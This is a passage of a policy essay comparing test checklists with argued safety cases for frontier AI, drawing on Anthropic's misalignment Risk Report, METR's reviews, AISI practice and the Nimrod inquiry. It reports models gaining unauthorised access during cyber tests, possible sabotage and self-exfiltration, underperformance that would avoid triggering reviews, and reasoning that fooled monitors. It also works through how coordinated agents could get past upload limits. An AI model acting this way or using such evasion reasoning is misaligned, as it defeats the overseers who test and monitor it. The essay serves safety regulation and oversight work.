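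Similarly, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, states that structured safety documentation should be required before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The decision on whether to proceed would then be made at several points during development instead of at the end.

AISI wants to work out good practices with developers and says these could later inform formal standards, but it is not asking to make them compulsory. The British parliament may want to go further. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in regulation, including controls on internal use and training, independent verification of safety claims, and a power to stop developers. Voluntary practices can change faster than law, which is useful while nobody knows which ones work, but a company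 under pressure from competitors can also drop them faster.

### Ways to revise a list

The simplest remedy is to revise the list on a schedule. China requires monthly updates to question banks, and the EU's Code ties its methods to the current state of the art. Scheduled revision would have forced AISI to reconsider internet access at some point, but perhaps not before July. It can also become a formality, since new questions about the same 31 risks will not reveal risks missing from the list.

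Expiry dates put the burden on whoever wants to keep an item. After the date, a passing result no longer counts unless somebody shows that the item is still informative. Testers can estimate a sensible date from past scores. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* reports that success on AISI's simplified tests of self-replication rose from under 5% in 2023 to more than 60% by mid-2025. Scores usually flatten as they approach 100%, so it is better to project the odds of success:

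odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

If p was 5% in mid-2023 and 60% in mid-2025, the odds rose from 0.053 to 1.5, a factor of about 5.3 a year. At that pace, p would reach 95% around the end of 2026, and the item should expire before then. An expired item needs a replacement, or the list will get shorter. Permissions should expire too. If AISI's decision to allow internet access had applied to only one generation of models, someone would have had to decide again for Mythos 5.

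A third approach is to review the list whenever a model becomes much more capable. For example, AISI could have reviewed how it contained its cyber tests after the first completed 32-step attack in April 2026, three months before the incident. This approach responds to progress better than scheduled reviews do, but it relies on measurements that can fail. A saturated test cannot show further gains, and a model that underperforms may never trigger a review. A serious incident at any developer should therefore also trigger one.

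None of these methods finds a risk that nobody has thought of. To find one, testers need time to explore without a fixed list, which the EU's Code already requires in some form. AISI's incident was in effect an unplanned exploration, in which models had a hard goal and a lot of freedom, and one of them did something AISI had never seen. Järviniemi and colleagues then turned that discovery into 100 scenarios that others can run on new models. Deliberately repeating this process would be a good way to write new items, provided the exploration is contained. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

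Monitoring after release can catch problems that earlier tests missed, but only after they start, and sometimes much later. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cyber tests and found three incidents. That search missed a group of transcripts, including one from January 2026 in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access. Anthropic found that transcript in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further cases as serious.

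A model's own justifications can also mislead monitors. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. Monitoring is therefore a poor reason to test less before release.

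### The case for leaving a test alone

The best argument for keeping test questions fixed is that only an unchanged test can show a trend. If a regulator replaces the questions every year, a fall in scores could mean that models have become weaker or that the questions have become harder.

Trends can matter as much as individual results. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI needed comparable tests of older and newer models to estimate this gap. When a closed model acquires a dangerous ability, a government could use the estimate to judge how long it has to prepare before open-weight models acquire it too.

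When evaluators replace a test, they can keep the trend going by running both versions on the same models for a while. Suppose last year's best model scored 90% on the old test but gets only 40% on the new one. If this year's best model scores 65% on the new test, it is clearly stronger, even though comparing its 65% with the earlier 90% would suggest a decline.

Evaluators could also keep a permanent core of secret items and rotate the rest. The core has to be fairly large. With 60 independent items, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 400 items. They should run the core with the same prompts and computing limits each time, then again with the best methods available. The first result shows how models have changed, and the second gives a better idea of what a capable attacker could do now, so the second is the one that should count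 towards a release decision.

Old test items are most harmful when people keep using them as a pass mark. A hacking test from 2024 can still show how much models have improved, but a developer should not be able to cite a result on it as evidence that a model from late 2026 is safe to release.

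## Reasoned safety arguments in place of lists

A developer can also write a full argument that a model's risk is low and let outsiders look for flaws in it. Anthropic did this in August 2026 for the risk that its models might act against the company's intentions. METR published its review in October and thought the conclusion was probably right but that the argument did not establish it.

### What Anthropic argued

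Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's position as of July 15, 2026. Its longest argument is about misalignment, which is when a model acts in ways its developer did not intend. The argument mainly covers Mythos 5 and an internal model slightly more capable overall. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February, though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating.

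Anthropic considered eight ways for a misaligned model to contribute to a catastrophe. The model could do poor work on safety research in general, or sabotage particular projects. It could hide flaws in code, poison the training data of later models, copy itself to outside computers, or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

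The argument has eight main claims. In the table, "pervasive" misalignment affects a model's behaviour in a wide range of situations, and "context-dependent" misalignment appears only in particular ones.

| Subject | Anthropic's claim |
|---|---|
| Ability to defeat oversight secretly | Models are unlikely to have it to a strong degree |
| Known misalignment | Expected harm is low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely to exist |
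| Unknown, severe and context-dependent misalignment | Expected harm is low |
| Catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely to be mitigated |
| Catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely to be mitigated |
| Routes to catastrophe | The company has considered enough of them |
| Misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately | Risk is low |

Most of the argument depends on the claim about secretly defeating oversight. Anthropic had seen no sign of severe hidden misalignment, but this is reassuring only if the company would have seen signs had there been any. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before any testing, that a model is severely misaligned, and that a well-aligned model always passes the tests. If the tests would expose a misaligned model 90% of the time, the chance that a model is misaligned after passing them is

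(0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 1.1%

If the model is good at hiding and the tests would expose it only 30% of the time, the same clean result leaves a chance of about 7%.

The claim about mitigation depends on four steps all holding: a model that tried to cause harm would probably try more than once, some attempts would happen where Anthropic was monitoring, the company would notice at least one, and it would act in time. If each step had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, all four would hold only 41% of the time. Repeated attempts also do less to improve the chance of detection if they all exploit the same blind spot, such as the one METR found in Anthropic's monitoring in March.

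The report acknowledges that models may be better at defeating oversight than Anthropic believes, that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, that they may recognise tests more often than the company thinks, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses other problems covered in the report, including a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. That case bears directly on the chain of four steps, because monitoring cannot catch attempts by agents that are not monitored.

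### METR's two answers

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR's conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review of the text.

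METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because it thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk, so their agreement is only modest evidence that the risk was low.

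METR therefore gave different answers on whether the risk is low and whether the report shows that it is. METR (2026) had done the same in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded by other evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

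A low rating that rests on good alignment training might carry over to a stronger model, but one that rests on limited ability will not. METR's evidence on ability was also thin. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not establish a limit. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The tests did not measure how well Mythos 5 could evade monitoring, but they show how hard it has become to prove that a model lacks an ability.

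METR's first review of this kind, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR agreed with the report's conclusion partly because the models had limited ability. The same reason has since had to support the conclusion for much stronger models, and at some point it will fail.

### What the public could not see

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public would therefore have found the argument more convincing than METR did.

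Anthropic withheld more in November, when it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

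Anthropic may have had good commercial and safety reasons for these redactions. But outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement instead of the evidence, and in October that judgement rested on one document that Anthropic wrote. A reviewer can help by stating which claim each redaction affects and whether the missing evidence strengthens or weakens it. In March, METR had examined five redacted passages in an earlier report and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). That is a better basis for such statements than the report alone.

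### How a safety case works

Anthropic's argument has the main parts of a safety case. The top claim specifies what is safe, for what use and for how long. Sub-claims are the reasons to believe it, and each needs evidence. Anthropic also states its doubts, meaning anything that could make a sub-claim false or the evidence misleading.

Suppose a company wants to use a new model as a coding agent for six months, and one risk is that the model copies itself, including its 2,000 gigabytes of weights, to an outside computer. The top claim is that this is very unlikely to happen during those six months. A short safety case might look like this, with items from an ordinary checklist as evidence.

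| Sub-claim | Checklist items used as evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely tries to copy itself | No attempts in 3,000 varied test runs | It may have recognised the tests |
| It cannot read its own weights | Agent accounts lack permission, and red-teamers failed to get around this | It may find an unknown software flaw |
| It cannot send the weights out in time | Each agent can upload at most 5 gigabytes a day | Several agents may work together |
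| Staff would stop a copy in progress | Staff stopped a simulated copy within an hour | The drill took place during working hours |

The four sub-claims are layers of defence, and the model would have to get past all of them to escape. Adding layers makes the case stronger if they fail independently. In Anthropic's chain, the failure of any one step would defeat the mitigation, so adding steps makes the case weaker.

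Writing out the reasoning can expose a weakness that a checklist would miss. At 5 gigabytes a day, one agent would need 400 days to upload 2,000 gigabytes, so it could not finish during a six-month project. But 1,200 agents, about as many as communicated with one another before the Hugging Face break-in, could together upload 6,000 gigabytes a day and finish in eight hours. An inspector with a checklist would only confirm that every agent had its limit. A reviewer of the safety case would ask why 5 gigabytes was low enough, and the company would have to do this calculation to answer. It could then apply the limit to all its agents' combined uploads.

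### The case against checklists

The general argument for replacing checklists with safety cases has four premises:

1. A list covers only failures that its authors foresaw.
2. Passing every item does not add up to safety.
3. Companies work on what is listed and neglect everything else.
4. If an item is missing, the assessor has to notice and show that it matters.

Lists cover only foreseen failures, as the incidents of July 2026 suggest, and safety arguments have the same limit. Anthropic's eight routes to catastrophe are the ones it thought of, and they cover neither an accident during a safety test nor harm from a route nobody has imagined. But a safety case requires the company to claim that its set of routes is sufficient, which gives critics a specific claim to challenge. A list can partly compensate for its limit by requiring testers to spend time exploring without a list.

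The premise about adding up is the strongest. The upload limits show how every item can pass while the whole system fails, and the same can happen with safeguards. Suppose a model has three filters that each stop 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, 0.1% of attacks get through. If the attacks that beat one filter also beat the other two, 10% get through. The checklist shows three passes in both cases. Items that test the whole system, such as the drill in the example, reduce the problem but cannot cover every combination.

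Working towards a checklist can be good or bad, depending on the item. A company that trains its model on test questions can raise its score without making the model safer. But if the item is to verify that a test computer is disconnected from the internet, the regulator wants companies to work towards it. Companies can also polish safety arguments, and an outsider may find a misleading argument harder to detect than an inflated score.

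The last premise is true of many checklists, but a regulator can write the rules differently. The EU's Code requires companies to look for risks beyond the four fixed ones and to justify accepting the overall risk. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer in principle, but in practice the reviewer still has to find the errors, usually with less information than the company has. For example, nobody at Anthropic was obliged to announce the miscounted survey answer, and METR had to spot it.

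The premises show that a completed checklist is not enough to establish safety. They do not show that regulators would do better without one.

### What lists are good at

A list can stop people from skipping a step they already know is necessary. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) found that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals introduced a 19-item checklist. But *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) found no significant fall in deaths or complications at 101 hospitals, possibly because some staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks properly.

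AI testers have also made mistakes that a short checklist might have prevented. In all four incidents in Anthropic's own cyber tests, Claude had internet access by mistake. Testers could have caught this without a theory of misalignment, by trying to open a web page from the test computer.

Lists also demand less judgement from an agency with few experts, and they are easier to compare than written arguments, where two developers who both rate a risk "low" may have different probabilities in mind. Anthropic's report is 186 pages long, so 30 similar reports a year would give a regulator about 5,600 pages to read. Reviewers would also have to work out what the reports left out, which is harder than reading them.

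This reply is only partly right, because a list moves the judgement to whoever writes it. The inspector may need little expertise to check for a 5-gigabyte limit, but the person writing the list must know enough to decide that the limit should apply to all agents combined.

### Arguments written to fit a conclusion

Safety cases have failed badly in other industries. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably touched a very hot air duct. The aircraft's safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up between 2001 and 2005, should have identified the danger but did not.

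Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The people responsible assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems presented its part as complete although it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the work without checking it properly.

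Safety arguments can also become tick-box exercises, as Haddon-Cave found with the Nimrod safety case. He warned that safety cases tend to become self-fulfilling prophecies because the people writing them argue that an aircraft is safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe. He proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand, with more input from the people who operate the equipment.

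Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She says engineers should instead look for the conditions under which the system would be unsafe, starting early enough to change the design. She also points out that there was little careful evidence that safety cases worked better than other methods of certification.

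Both criticisms apply to AI. Anthropic's argument relies partly on experience with its earlier models, much as the Nimrod team relied on the aircraft's long service. That experience is evidence, but it covers only a few years and weaker systems. Anthropic has also sometimes interpreted incidents too favourably. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, who works on AI safety, criticised a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed its models' hacking of outsiders on misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from that position, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

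Supporters of safety cases can reply that outside review is meant to catch this kind of bias, and that METR's reviews have been much more critical than QinetiQ's. Anthropic also invited criticism from inside the company, and *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) came out with an internal review as well as METR's. The August 2026 report includes a review by Claude, which is a weak check on an argument about whether Claude models might deceive the company.

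But METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in October 2025 and in May, October and November 2026, even when it found the evidence inadequate. An official who read only the conclusions would see a series of approvals. Reviewers should therefore say separately whether the argument is adequate, and regulators should decide in advance what happens if the risk is probably low but the developer has not shown it. Requiring a better argument before the next, more capable model seems reasonable, but recalling the current one would be hard to justify on that basis alone.

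Leveson's criticism also suggests dividing the work between two teams. One could write the case for release while the other, with the same access and its own budget, tries to construct a believable path to catastrophe. If the second team succeeds, the developer would have to block the path or explain why it is too unlikely to matter. This would cost more than ordinary review, but it would have experts look for failures, something *The Nimrod Review* found missing.

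### A minimum list under an argued case

Regulators could combine the two methods by requiring every developer to complete a minimum list and then argue from the results, together with any other evidence, that the model is safe enough. Failing an item would normally block the release, however good the argument, and a developer that passed every item would still need to make the argument before release.

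The checklist should contain items that an inspector can verify with little judgement and that almost any convincing safety case would need. The safety argument should address whether the evidence is sufficient.

| Subject | Minimum list | Argued case |
|---|---|---|
| Test environment | Staff checked network access before every run | Why an agent that misbehaves could not harm outsiders |
| Internal monitoring | The monitors receive records from every agent | Why they would catch a model that tries to avoid them |
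| Dangerous abilities | Testers ran the required tests with safeguards off | Why the results rule out the feared harm |
| Withheld evidence | The reviewer saw every redacted passage | Which sub-claims depend on those passages |

The EU's Code is already close to this design, with four fixed risks, rules for testing and a duty to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. But its list is weak because many of its rules use vague words such as "adequate" and "appropriate". A few exact items would give the AI Office something to check quickly while it examined the harder parts of the argument.

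Reviewing the arguments would take a substantial share of the Office's staff. If five people each spent 20 working days on every model, reviewing 30 models a year would take 3,000 working days, or about 14 people working full time. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in August. The Office could save time by reviewing only what had changed since a model's predecessor, as long as reviewers regularly rechecked the whole argument. Otherwise a mistake could survive many updates, as could happen with the Code's safe reference models.

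Each safety case should also state when it stops applying. If the argument depends on a model being unable to evade monitoring, the case should specify the test result that would undermine that assumption and require a new case once a model reaches that result. METR's experience with Mythos 5 shows that such a test has to be hard enough that models don't reach its maximum score. The case should also have an expiry date, like the items on a checklist.

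A hybrid could still become a paperwork exercise if developers learned which paragraphs reviewers accept and copied them from one model to the next. Limiting the length of the safety case and requiring the staff who run the model to write it would help. Exceptions are another danger, because a developer under pressure will have a clever argument that a missing item does not matter. The regulator could allow exceptions but publish each one with the reason, so that other developers and researchers could challenge it.

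The reviews should improve the list over time. The monitoring flaw that METR found at Anthropic in March was specific to that company's systems, but the general check is simple. A developer sends a harmless marked message through every type of agent and confirms that it reaches the monitors. Once one review shows the need for such a check, a regulator can require it of every developer.
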